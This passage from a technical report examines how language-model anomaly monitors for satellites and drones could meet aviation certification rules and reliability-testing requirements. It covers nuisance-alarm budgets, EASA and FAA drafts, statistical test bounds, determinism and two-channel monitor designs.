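A requirement for credibility should limit false alarms directly, which the alarm contiguity score that Liu and colleagues used does not do.

A nuisance-alarm budget is the maximum number of unnecessary alarms an operator should receive in a given period. It should apply to the operator rather than to each monitor, because interruptions from different systems add up. Suppose a team looks after 50 satellites and accepts one nuisance alarm a week. Each satellite can then cause about one a year. If a satellite's monitor gives a verdict every 10 seconds, that allows about one isolated false flag in 3 million verdicts.

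The requirement should set a minimum precision as well as a limit on the number of alarms. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) reports 315 conflict alerts over 11 months in the upper airspace of West Africa, about one a day, and warns that frequent false alarms may lead controllers to disregard alerts. One alert a day is little interruption, but if most of the alerts were false, controllers would have little reason to believe the next one. If each of the 50 satellites has eight anomalies a year and the monitor catches 70% of them, one false alarm per satellite per year gives a precision of about 85%.

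A monitor that acts by itself needs a separate limit on unnecessary actions, counted per flight or per hour of operation. One unnecessary manoeuvre can do more damage than many unnecessary messages, so this limit should usually be much stricter than the limit on false warnings.

### What counts as a nuisance

Whether a monitor stays within its nuisance-alert budget depends on how "nuisance" is defined. Allendoerfer and colleagues studied 607 conflict alerts and 178 low-altitude warnings from 22 US facilities. They counted an alert as a nuisance if it was valid under the program's rules but gave the controller no useful information. By this definition, 81–87% of the conflict alerts and 87–97% of the low-altitude warnings were nuisances.

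The published figures show where the upper estimate for conflict alerts probably comes from. At the centres that handle aircraft en route, controllers did not respond to 62% of these alerts. Across all facilities, when controllers did respond to a conflict, they had acted before the alert in 67% of cases. Counting both groups as nuisances gives

0.62 + 0.38 × 0.67 = 0.87.

Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, put the nuisance share at the same centres at 62%, counting every alert that got no response. Wickens and colleagues counted only false alerts and found a share of 45% in their own sample. A supplier and a customer could therefore report figures as different as 45% and 62% for the same kind of alert without either making a mistake.

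Counting every unanswered alert as a nuisance could overstate the number of nuisance alerts, because controllers may have wrongly ignored some true ones. Allendoerfer and colleagues found no operational error or deviation in any of the unanswered cases, which makes their estimate more credible. The same check would be slower for a satellite, because the consequences of an ignored alarm may take months to appear.

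Before testing a monitor, satellite operators would have to decide which alarms count as nuisances. Most operators would count an alarm about a commanded manoeuvre, but a repeated alarm about a known fault may be useful if the fault is getting worse. Ideally, operators would label the alarms during the test, since developers benefit from a narrow definition of a nuisance alarm.

### Who may silence the monitor

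FAA rules allowed facilities to suppress the low-altitude warning temporarily if the warning would adversely affect "operational priorities", and called for a brief written report. The temporary suppression at Guam lasted two and a half years. After the accident, the FAA surveyed 105 air traffic staff at several facilities, and they disagreed about who had authority to change the warning's settings.

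A better rule would name the person who can approve a suppression, limit it to the smallest possible area or set of signals, and give it an end date. Allendoerfer and colleagues recommend something like the snooze button on an alarm clock, so that a suppressed alert returns automatically under certain conditions. A satellite's temperature alarm, for example, might return if the temperature has risen further since the operator dismissed it.

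Everyone who depends on the monitor also needs to know when it is off. At Aspen's airport in Colorado, the FAA had switched off the low-altitude warning because of false alerts in the mountains, and it said it had informed pilots. For Guam, a 1995 inspection report mentioned a notice to pilots, but neither the NTSB nor the FAA could find one.

After a monitor is switched back on, somebody has to check that its alarms reach the right person. In September 1999, two years after the crash, FAA managers wrongly reported that the tower at Guam was receiving audible low-altitude alarms. The equipment was in place, but the alarms did not sound there because the radar centre never transferred responsibility for aircraft to the tower in the computer system. A test with a simulated low aircraft would have exposed the problem.

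Investigators at Guam could draw the silenced area on a map, but it can be harder to see that somebody has silenced a learned monitor. Raising the alarm threshold has this effect, and so can marking a false detection as normal before the next retraining, as engineers do at the German Aerospace Center. With a language model, adding one sentence to the prompt may be enough. For instance, an instruction to ignore temperature changes after a manoeuvre could also suppress the alarm for a heater that failed during the manoeuvre. To find which faults a language model no longer reports, engineers would have to replay past and simulated faults after every such change.

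## Aviation's draft rules for learned systems

Engineers wrote the rules for the altitude warning at Guam, so investigators could work out exactly why it failed to sound. Regulators rely on this kind of transparency to approve aviation software. Nobody can read a language model's rules in the same way, and regulators in Europe and the United States are still deciding what other evidence to accept. The regulators' draft rules cover aircraft, drones and air traffic control, but satellite operators face much the same questions.

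### From the severity of a failure to a line of code

Before approval, engineers work out the worst effect a software failure could have. This effect sets an assurance level from A to E. DO-178C, the standard for airborne software (called ED-12C in Europe), lists what developers must show at each level, including how thoroughly their tests exercise the code.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests have to exercise |
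|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic, usually with many deaths | Every decision in the code, and each condition's separate effect on it |
| B | Hazardous, with serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Every decision, with both outcomes |
| C | Major, such as a much higher workload for the crew | Every statement |
| D | Minor, such as a slightly higher workload | No set share of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | DO-178C sets no objectives |

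At levels A to C, developers also trace each line of code to a requirement. Suppose the software must sound an alarm when the oil temperature stays above 120 degrees for five seconds. A reviewer can find the lines that check the temperature and time the five seconds, and a tester can try 119 and 121 degrees. A line that matches no requirement may do something nobody intended. At level D, developers test the software against its overall requirements and don't have to trace individual lines.

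A trained model breaks this chain. One layer of a neural network calculates

y = g(Wx + b),

where x is the input, g is a simple fixed function, and training sets the numbers in W and b. The code for this formula is the same whether the network recognises runways or translates French. The behaviour depends on W and b, and a language model has billions of such numbers. No reviewer can point to the ones that implement the 120-degree limit.

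The coverage tests also become almost meaningless. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all of a network's neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage. People often train a model because they can't write down what it should do, so there may be no precise requirement to trace.

### What the European regulator proposes

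On 10 November 2025, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first draft rules for AI for public comment, as Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07. EASA presents the proposal as aviation's response to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. The technical ideas come from a series of non-binding concept papers, which EASA can already refer to when it assesses individual products.

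A conference paper by EASA (2026) describes four AI levels. At Level 0, the system processes information in the background and has no link to decisions. At Level 1, it assists a person, who decides. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from the assurance levels A to E, so an advisory system can still need a high assurance level if a pilot would have no other way of noticing an error.

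Developers also have to define the operating domain, the conditions in which the system is supposed to work. For a drone monitor, these might include the type of drone, the phases of flight, the weather and the sampling rate of each sensor. The domain partly replaces the trace from code to requirement, because developers can show that the system was working within conditions they had tested it in, even though they can't show which rule produced an output.

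Training and test data must be representative of the domain, correctly labelled and free of critical gaps. Developers must document how they produced each version of the model, from the raw data to the final training run.

EASA calls the central idea "learning assurance", which means taking planned steps to find and correct errors in the learning process so that there is adequate confidence in the finished model. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, developers have to test the model on independent data, quantify how well it generalises and check how it responds to small disturbances. They must also show that moving the model from the training computer to the aircraft's hardware doesn't degrade its behaviour.

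Explainability involves giving pilots short, reliable explanations in time to act on them, and giving engineers and accident investigators enough recorded data to reconstruct what happened. Monitoring continues after approval because performance can decline if the aircraft, its sensors or its use changes. The amount of evidence required for all of this depends on the risk.

### What the drafts cover so far

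The November 2025 proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and systems that learn from data with or without labels. Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025) reports that EASA expects to extend it later to other techniques, including generative models. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that EASA also invited comments from the drone industry.

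The proposal does not yet cover language models, although they are deep neural networks. EASA's concept paper of March 2024 classed them as "hybrid AI", a category for combinations of techniques, and left that category for later issues of the paper. The agency kept this classification in November 2025, when Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* gave language models as an example of hybrid AI.

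EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on 3 June and accepted comments until 12 August. It adds Level 3, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and symbolic AI (reasoning from explicit facts and rules). mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an anonymous summary of the opening chapters, reports that language models are now in scope too, and that developers could use off-the-shelf models, with strict limits on how critical the function is and a careful evaluation of performance. This is the most favourable sign so far for a language-model monitor, but the paper is a draft, and the guidance would not be binding even in its final form.

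EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Its terms of reference list rules for aircrew, air traffic control and aerodromes, among others. The agency's September 2026 account of its recent work includes the first proposal and Issue 03 but no second proposal. That month, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) described EASA as still moving towards domain-specific requirements.

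Industry is writing its own standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, to cover the learned components that DO-178C leaves out. In August 2025, the committee was working through about 1,800 comments and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

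The standard's first issue will cover only supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and only up to assurance level C. The model must not keep learning in service. An off-the-shelf language model can meet the ban on learning in service, but developers usually train these models on unlabelled text and then with reinforcement learning, so they fall outside the standard.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started with individual products instead of general rules. In 2025, according to Bezzecchi and colleagues, it handled new AI questions case by case in documents called issue papers. Its 2024 roadmap distinguishes "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" ones, which keep changing. The FAA intends to begin with learned systems in less critical roles.

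Cofer's employer, Collins Aerospace, provided an early example, a small neural network at assurance level D that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins described the network's design, operating domain, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that the network meets the existing rules.

This precedent is only partly helpful for language models. Collins's network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, so engineers presumably had correct answers to compare its outputs with. No algorithm gives the correct verdict on every stretch of telemetry that a language model would monitor. Collins also knew exactly what data it had trained its network on, which a company deploying a language model may not know.

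### The same model as adviser and as actor

An off-the-shelf language model could monitor a delivery drone in an advisory role, running on the ground and telling the remote pilot when the telemetry looks wrong. Alternatively, it could run on board and be able to make the drone land.

The advisory version belongs to Level 1. If the pilot still has the conventional alarms, a failure might have only a minor effect, and assurance level D could be enough. But if the operator later removes those alarms because the model seems better, a missed fault becomes more dangerous, and the same software would need a higher assurance level. EASA also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself. It expects that person to have a realistic role, training, and a way to recover from errors.

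The version that acts is Level 2 if the pilot can override it in time and Level 3 if not. The drone monitor AESOP, which diverts the drone without human approval, would probably be Level 3, which the November 2025 proposal does not cover.

Its assurance level is a greater obstacle. A drone that lands on a crowd could kill people, which suggests level A or B. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that EASA will initially exclude learned components at these levels, and ED-324 also excludes them. EASA does not reduce the level just because the model is a small part of a larger system.

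Developers can reduce the risk by limiting what the model controls. A conventional program could check which landing sites are clear, and the model could choose only among those. A wrong choice would then usually result in a failed delivery rather than a death. The conventional program would need approval at the higher level, and checking for people on the ground may require a learned component.

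### A domain that has to include the unexpected

A language model accepts almost any text, so its developers first have to narrow its task. They can fix the prompt, the list of signals and the length of each window of data. An ordinary program can then reject inputs with missing signals or impossible values before they reach the model.

This works well for the format of the input, but the operating domain of a monitor is unusually hard to define. A monitor has to keep working in abnormal conditions, when most other learned systems can stop, so its domain must include faults, some of them new. Rejecting every strange input would also remove many of the anomalies the monitor is supposed to find.

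One solution is to treat each rejected input as an alarm. The advisory version can alert the pilot that the data lie outside the tested domain. On board, a conventional controller would have to take over with a safe default, and every unusual but harmless input that triggered it would count against the limit on unnecessary actions. Developers also have little help in defining the boundary of the tested domain. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes a method because EASA gives no further guidance on the concepts involved.

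### Training data that nobody can inspect

Companies that release a model's weights, the numbers set in training, usually don't release the training data. A few research groups release both, but no one could check that much text for errors, and most of it has nothing to do with aircraft. A developer who uses such a model therefore can't meet EASA's data requirements for the original training.

The available answer is to freeze the model and rely on independent tests. Suppose the developer fixes the model and its prompt first, then tests it on n independent windows. With 95% confidence, the true error rate is at most

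test error + √(ln 20 / 2n).

For 1,000 windows, the second term is about 0.04, so if the model gets 5% of them wrong, its true error rate on data of the same kind is below 9%. The formula doesn't depend on the training data.

A guarantee based on the training examples is much harder to get. The simplest one must hold for every possible setting of the weights, which replaces ln 20 with k ln 2 + ln 20, where k is the number of bits in the model. A model with 7 billion parameters at four bits each has 28 billion bits, so getting the second term down to 0.04 would take about 6 trillion independent examples. More refined methods need fewer, but for an off-the-shelf model, separate tests are the practical way to meet EASA's requirement for a measure of generalisation.

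The test data also have to be new to the model. Public telemetry, such as the NASA and ESA benchmarks, may be in its training text, and nobody can rule this out if the training data are unknown. Recordings that the operator has never published, or that were made after the weights were released, avoid this problem.

The bound still applies only to data like the test data, and neighbouring windows are not independent. An error rate of 9% would be far too high for a monitor that gives thousands of verdicts a day. For an advisory monitor at level D, a larger test of this kind might persuade a regulator to accept a model with unknown training data. Such a test would be much weaker support for a monitor that acts, because hidden flaws may appear only in situations the test did not include.

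### Versions that change

If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the supplier may update or withdraw it. The operator's test results may then be for a model that is no longer in use. Such changes conflict with the FAA's preference for learned systems and EASA's emphasis on a fixed model under version control.

Open weights largely address this. The operator can download them, store them on its own computers and use a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, to confirm that they have not changed. Running the model on those computers also keeps confidential telemetry in-house.

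The prompt, worked examples, number format, software libraries and processor can all affect the verdict, so they have to stay fixed along with the weights. The number format alone made a large difference in Runwal and colleagues' car monitor. If the hardware or software that runs the model changes, the concept papers require an analysis of which evidence the developers have to produce again.

If the model searches old fault reports before it answers, adding a report can change its verdicts even though its weights are frozen. The operator would also have to release the archive of reports in numbered versions and replay past and simulated faults before each release.

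Freezing also means that the operator can't simply install a better model, which may appear within months. The frozen model may become less suitable as the drone's parts age. An advisory monitor could run beside its successor for a while, with the pilot seeing only the approved version's alarms. If the monitor can act, its successor could run in the same way, but this wouldn't show how the successor's actions would change the flight.

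### Output that varies between runs

A language model produces its answer in small pieces of text called tokens. At each step, it calculates a probability for every possible token, and the program that runs it usually picks one at random according to these probabilities. This is one reason Gu and colleagues got different results from all ten runs on the same signal. The program can avoid this source of variation by always picking the most probable token or by using a fixed list of random numbers.

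Some variation may remain because computers round their calculations. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and adds 1,000 + 4 + 4. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000 twice and gets 1,000. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Graphics processors split long sums into parts, and the split can depend on how many requests they are handling. If "normal" and "anomaly" are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can reverse the verdict.

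Fixed-order computation removes this variation. The operator runs the same software on the same type of processor, handles windows in a fixed way and makes the program add numbers in the same order each time. This is usually slower, but identical inputs then give identical outputs, so an investigator can replay an alarm exactly.

A narrow output format makes the verdict easier to use. The program can allow only certain tokens, such as "normal" and "anomaly", so the model can't produce an unreadable answer. It can also compare the probability of "anomaly" with an adjustable threshold.

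These measures make the monitor repeatable, but they do not by themselves make it robust to small changes in its input. Real telemetry never repeats exactly, and a repeatable model may still change its verdict when a temperature differs by a hundredth of a degree. In the satellite replay by Liu and colleagues, adding normal data to the prompt changed the model's verdicts on the same telemetry.

Developers can test for this by adding small, realistic disturbances to recorded windows and counting how many verdicts change. In the advisory version, an unstable verdict appears as a flickering alarm, which a pilot may learn to ignore. In the onboard version, a single wrong verdict could make the drone land.

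### Timing that is hard to bound

DO-178C requires developers to consider the longest time that their software could take to run. With a language model, this depends mainly on the length of the answer, which nobody knows in advance. A limit on the number of tokens gives

longest time = r + N·t,

where r is the longest time needed to read the prompt, N the maximum number of tokens and t the longest time per token. As an invented example, let r be 0.4 seconds and t 0.05 seconds. A one-token verdict then takes at most 0.45 seconds, while an answer of 200 tokens takes up to 10.4.

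The formula is only as accurate as its values for r and t. With a fixed prompt length, the number of calculations per token has a known limit, but heat, memory traffic and other programs can slow a graphics processor down. Measuring many runs shows the slowest time so far, which may not be the slowest possible. A simpler processor running no other programs would be more predictable, but probably too slow for a large model.

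A separate timer can enforce a deadline whatever happens inside the model. If the model missed the deadline in the advisory version, the screen would show that there is no verdict, and the pilot could rely on the other alarms. On board, a conventional controller would carry out a default action, such as landing at a site it had already checked. The timer sets a strict limit on the delay, but the rest of the system has to handle every late answer as a failure.

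Short answers can also be less accurate, as GPT-4's were in the drone tests by Sinha and colleagues. Putting the verdict before the explanation guarantees a verdict in time but loses the benefit of reasoning first. An advisory monitor can often wait for the reasoning, but a monitor that acts may have to use a less accurate method.

### Explanations and checks in service

A language model easily produces a readable explanation, but EASA also wants explanations to be reliable. Developers can require the model to name the signals and times that support its verdict, then have an ordinary program check these claims against the telemetry. This check catches an invented temperature reading, but it can't show that the temperature was the real reason for the alarm or that the diagnosis is correct.

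In the advisory version, the model's explanation may be enough to help a pilot decide what to check. When the drone acts within a second, no one reads the explanation until afterwards. Investigators would depend on stored inputs and exact replays, which would show what answer the model gave, but not why.

In service, the operator can record every verdict and count unnecessary alarms against the agreed limit. Missed faults are harder to count because a person or another monitor has to find them. Landing in response to an alarm can also end the flight before anyone can tell whether the alarm was right, so engineers would have to inspect the drone and simulate the rest of the flight.

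### Using the model as a tool

A developer could avoid many of these problems by using the language model only to write a fixed, conventional detector. According to EASA's 2026 conference paper, AI tools may not need separate approval if someone fully and independently verifies their output. The detector would then go through the usual approval process, and the model's training data and response time would not matter in flight.

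The amount of work saved depends on the detector. Engineers can trace a rule about oil temperature to a requirement, just as they could if a person had written it. The detector that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote for single signals would be harder to approve because it compares each window with past data. Its matrix Σ contains 190 distinct numbers learned from those data, so the data would still need checking. Checking them is a much smaller task than checking a language model, but unlike a language model, the detector can't interpret an unfamiliar scene or a pilot's notes.

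### Too strict, too loose, or the wrong kind of evidence

Digital Watch's *EU aviation regulator opens debate on AI oversight and safety* reports critics' warnings that companies may need to invest heavily to comply, which could slow development and weaken their competitive position. Bezzecchi and two colleagues say that separate American and European approvals could make learned systems too expensive to be worth developing. All three work for companies that would benefit from a common process, but the two approvals do duplicate work.

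EASA's answer is to ask for less evidence where the risk is lower. It also wants to leave room for controlled experiments in lower-risk areas, according to AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025). This works well for an extra advisory monitor, whose failure would leave the existing alarms in place, but it doesn't help a small company that wants its language model to control a drone.

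Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers black-box systems unsuitable and rejects lower standards for AI. EASA agrees that introducing AI can't lower safety expectations. Yet mefby's summary of Proposed Issue 03 describes a "net safety benefit" rule that could reduce the required assurance level by one if a system makes operations safer overall. The reduction would not apply to the most catastrophic failures, and an EASA board would judge each case.

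The rule has a sensible purpose, since keeping out a monitor that prevents crashes also leads to deaths. But developers would have to show the benefit before they received the reduction, and that benefit depends on how many real faults the monitor catches and how people respond to its false alarms. The draft would let developers collect evidence in "shadow operations", similar to the silent trial of the sepsis monitor in San Diego. Developers can count alarms in such a trial, but they can't learn whether pilots would act on them correctly.

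The FAA is concerned that ED-324 emphasises the development process more than the finished model. This is the most relevant objection for off-the-shelf language models, because a developer who downloads one can't document how another company trained it, but can measure its errors and its sensitivity to small changes. The FAA's approach therefore seems to suit such models better.

However, the FAA also expects developers to cover the whole range of valid inputs with data. With 45 signals, dividing each signal's values into just ten ranges gives 10⁴⁵ combinations. Many of them could never occur, but developers can test only a tiny share of the rest. Regulators ask for evidence about the development process partly to make up for this gap in testing. At level D, they could perhaps accept tests of the finished model instead. At higher levels, the permitted failure rates are so low that showing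 compliance by testing alone would take an enormous number of tests.

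## How much testing would show that a monitor is reliable

For the most critical systems on an airliner, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this target is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft with one such system each would still have about a one-in-ten chance of a failure over 30 years.

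Testing a system for long enough to show that it meets the target is impractical. In the same year, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long a test would take for a system that may fail on only one 10-hour mission in a billion. On average, the first failure would take 1.1 million years to occur with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

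An advisory monitor does not need to be nearly as reliable. But by the same arithmetic, even modest claims about its reliability take a long time to prove when faults are rare.

### The rule of three

Suppose a monitor misses each fault with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it gets through n faults without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of p or more with 95% confidence, the test has to be long enough that such a monitor would have at most a 5% chance of a perfect record:

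(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p).

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. This gives the rule of three, which states that after n trials without a failure, the failure probability is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Likewise, after T hours without a failure, the failure rate is below about 3/T per hour, so the billion-hour target would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

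Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by a different method. If someone starts with no opinion about a system and it then runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will survive another s hours is, for them, t / (t + s). A system that has run for a year without failing therefore has an even chance of surviving a second year.

The reliability requirement for a system that works continuously is stated as a failure rate. For a system that acts only when something else goes wrong, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown, it is stated as a probability of failure on demand. A monitor needs a failure rate for false alarms, which can happen at any time, and a probability of failure on demand for missed faults, which can happen only when there is a fault.

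### Three months or 37 years

The next table applies these formulas to the example satellite, which has eight anomalies a year. All the claims are at 95% confidence.

| Claim | Perfect record needed | Time on one satellite |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of at least 90% | 29 anomalies, none missed | 3.6 years |
| Recall of at least 95% | 59 anomalies, none missed | 7.4 years |
| Recall of at least 99% | 299 anomalies, none missed | 37 years |
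| At most one false alarm a month | no false alarms | 3 months |
| At most one false alarm a year | no false alarms | 3 years |

The real waiting times for anomalies would be somewhat shorter, because ESA stretched the timeline from which the figure of eight a year comes.

Even a monitor that catches 95% of anomalies has only a 23% chance of catching 29 in a row. Operators could instead agree beforehand on a longer test that allows some misses. One miss in 46 anomalies, or two in 61, also supports a recall of 90%, but those tests would take about six and eight years, respectively.

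Engineers would probably not leave the monitor unchanged for that long, since they would naturally try to fix the cause of a miss. Littlewood and Strigini give figures from a military-style command and control system whose developers kept testing and fixing it. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the average time between failures grew less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Changing a language model's prompt may affect every verdict, so the old version's record is weak evidence about the new one. Engineers can test the new version on the recorded anomalies, but the test is no longer independent if they used those anomalies to improve the prompt.

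Twenty-nine anomalies may also amount to fewer than 29 separate tests. Kotowski and colleagues sorted the 200 annotated events of ESA's Mission 1 into only 22 classes. If 15 of the 29 anomalies were the same reset repeated, catching all 15 would show little about how the monitor would handle a leaking thruster.

False alarms are much easier to test, because every hour of normal operation provides data. A monitor that averages one false alarm a year has a 78% chance of passing the three-month test. But the three months have to be typical. If they include no eclipses, large manoeuvres or instrument changes, the test doesn't measure false alarms during those events and should run for longer.

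Operators can test a monitor in shadow mode, running it on live data and recording its alarms without acting on them. Engineers then check each alarm against the telemetry and the command log. Within months, this can show whether false alarms are rare enough, but too few faults occur to show whether the monitor catches enough of them. The count of faults also leaves out any that both the monitor and the engineers overlook.

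A hospital can answer both questions quickly. At the rate of sepsis cases in San Diego's silent trial, it would see 29 cases in ten days and 299 in 14 weeks.

### Substitutes for real anomalies

Satellite engineers therefore have to find test cases elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisit their earlier argument in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* and note that faster computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubts are whether the test conditions are realistic and whether the answers are scored correctly. They also reject a single numerical limit for all software, because the strongest defensible claim depends on the system and the evidence about it.

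**Fault injection** means causing faults on purpose. The cheapest method is to edit recorded telemetry, for example by freezing a reading or adding a drift. Engineers can produce hundreds of faults this way and know exactly when each one starts. The method assumes that they have thought of the faults that will really occur, in roughly the right proportions. Suppose the injected kinds make up 80% of real anomalies, and the monitor catches 99% of those but only 40% of the others. Its recall in service is

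0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.87,

and injecting more faults of the same kinds would never reveal the gap.

Editing one signal also leaves the others unchanged, whereas a real fault inside the control loop would spread to them. Injecting faults into real hardware, as SpaceHMchat did with its power-system rig, reproduces this spread, at least among the parts on the rig.

**Simulation** calculates the effects instead. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* describes tests of a wildfire detector for satellites in a mission simulator connected to the target hardware. Such a test can show that the computer is too slow or that the model is wrong. The test relies on the simulator behaving like the satellite under abnormal conditions. Engineers need simulators because real failures are rare, so they can compare a simulator with years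 of normal telemetry but with few failures.

**Replaying past failures** uses real data but assumes that future failures will resemble past ones. The records include only failures that somebody noticed, so a monitor may score well on them and still miss subtler faults. A language model's training data may also include accounts of well-known failures, which could inflate its score. A new satellite has no failures of its own to replay.

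**Pooling anomalies across a fleet** shortens the wait. Fifty satellites with eight anomalies each a year would produce 29 in under four weeks and 299 in nine months. Pooling assumes that the monitor works about equally well on every satellite, but a recall of 95% across the fleet could mean 100% on 45 satellites and 50% on the other five. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a new product may not belong to the population used to judge it, and they knew of no convincing way to measure similarity for software. Kotowski and colleagues found large differences between the signals of different missions, so pooling is most defensible for satellites of the same design. But those satellites also share design defects, and 50 anomalies caused by the same battery defect would test the monitor much less than 50 different ones.

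Failing any of these tests is strong evidence against a monitor, but passing one supports only a claim about the kinds of fault it included. Combining several kinds of evidence justifies more confidence than any one kind alone, but in Littlewood and Strigini's analysis the gain was small compared with the confidence needed to meet the strictest requirements.

### Letting a simple program keep control

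Engineers can also design the system so that less depends on the part they cannot test fully. In the Simplex design, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the machine most of the time, and a simple, verified controller takes over before it is too late to bring the machine back to safety. Runtime assurance is the general name for this approach, and the standard ASTM F3269 describes how to use it for aircraft with complex functions.

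Suppose a drone flying at 10 metres a second must not cross a boundary. It takes half a second to switch controllers and then brakes at 2 metres per second squared. The distance it needs is

v·t + v² / 2a = 10 × 0.5 + 10² / (2 × 2) = 30 metres.

A program that switches the drone to braking 30 metres before the boundary, plus a margin for wind and position errors, keeps it inside the boundary no matter what the complex controller does. Engineers have to verify the position reading, the distance calculation, the switch and the braking, but not the complex controller.

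This architecture depends on the program that decides when to switch, so a language model would be a poor choice for that job. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) argues that language models could help translate written requirements into formal rules or predict what may happen next, but that enforcement must remain formal. If a prediction is unreliable, the system should ignore it and return to classical monitoring. The paper is a proposal without experiments. It restricts the language model's role more than the drone monitor AESOP does, in which a language model chooses the escape route.

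Satellite operators could add a language model alongside the existing limit checks, so that an alarm from either reaches them and the model cannot silence the checks. If the limit checks catch 60% of anomalies, the combination catches at least 60%, even if the model is useless. The model's recall determines whether it is worth having, but operators do not need to prove that recall before they start using the model. They do need to show first that it raises few false alarms, which they can do in shadow mode.

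The guarantee holds only if the model's false alarms do not lead operators to ignore the limit alarms as well, and operators do not widen the limits because they have come to trust the model. The model could add a note to a limit alarm, such as "probably the manoeuvre planned for 14:00", as long as the alarm still appears.

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an airliner incident in which one component overrode another's alarm. In February 2005, two engines stopped on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfers gave the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate unit also monitored the fuel levels, but the warning computer ignored its low-fuel alarm unless both fuel computers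 had failed. The paper suggests that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms, since the fuel computers had data from more sensors. The crew landed at Amsterdam, and the investigators recommended that the separate unit always be able to trigger the warning.

### Why a second monitor may add little

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of faults. If their misses were independent, both would miss only 1%. But some faults are hard for any monitor to detect. Let 90% of faults be easy, with each monitor missing 2% of them, and 10% hard, with each missing 82%. Each monitor still misses 10% overall, but the share that both miss is

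0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 0.068.

Adding the second monitor reduces the misses from 10% to 6.8%. In general,

P(both miss) = p_A·p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are the overall miss rates, and θ_A and θ_B are the chances that each monitor misses a given fault. The covariance is large when both find the same faults hard.

Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Two language models trained on much the same text and given the same telemetry would probably miss many of the same problems too.

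Testing very reliable systems cannot rule out that versions fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli give the example of versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they instead failed together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure.

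### A complex monitor paired with a possibly perfect one

Littlewood and Rushby found a way around this problem for pairs of channels in which one is very simple. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main one has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it has no faults. The other is hard-wired and much simpler, and it might have no design faults.

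Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel A fails on a random demand. Let p_B be the probability that the simple channel B is imperfect, where a perfect channel would never fail on any demand, however long it ran. The argument then has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B fails every time A does.
3. B's perfection is a fixed property that does not change from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, a failure of A on one demand therefore gives no information about whether B is perfect, and the probabilities multiply.

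The result is

P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B.

The third step does not work when both channels are complex, because one channel's failure on a demand suggests that the demand is hard for both.

The channels can still share a mistake, such as a wrong requirement or a faulty sensor that both use. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this by adding a common-cause term, C, so the total becomes C + p_A × p_B. In their example, p_A is 1 in 1,000, p_B is 1 in 100 and C is 1 in 100,000, so the total is 2 in 100,000. If p_A and p_B were both 1 in 10,000, the total would still be about 1 in 100,000, nearly all of it from C, so improving either channel further would hardly reduce it.

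For a satellite, A could be a language model and B a few lines of code that raise an alarm when the battery voltage is too low. Suppose the model misses 30% of dangerous voltage drops, there is a 1% chance that the simple check is imperfect, and C is 0.1%. Then

P(both miss) ≤ 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.004.

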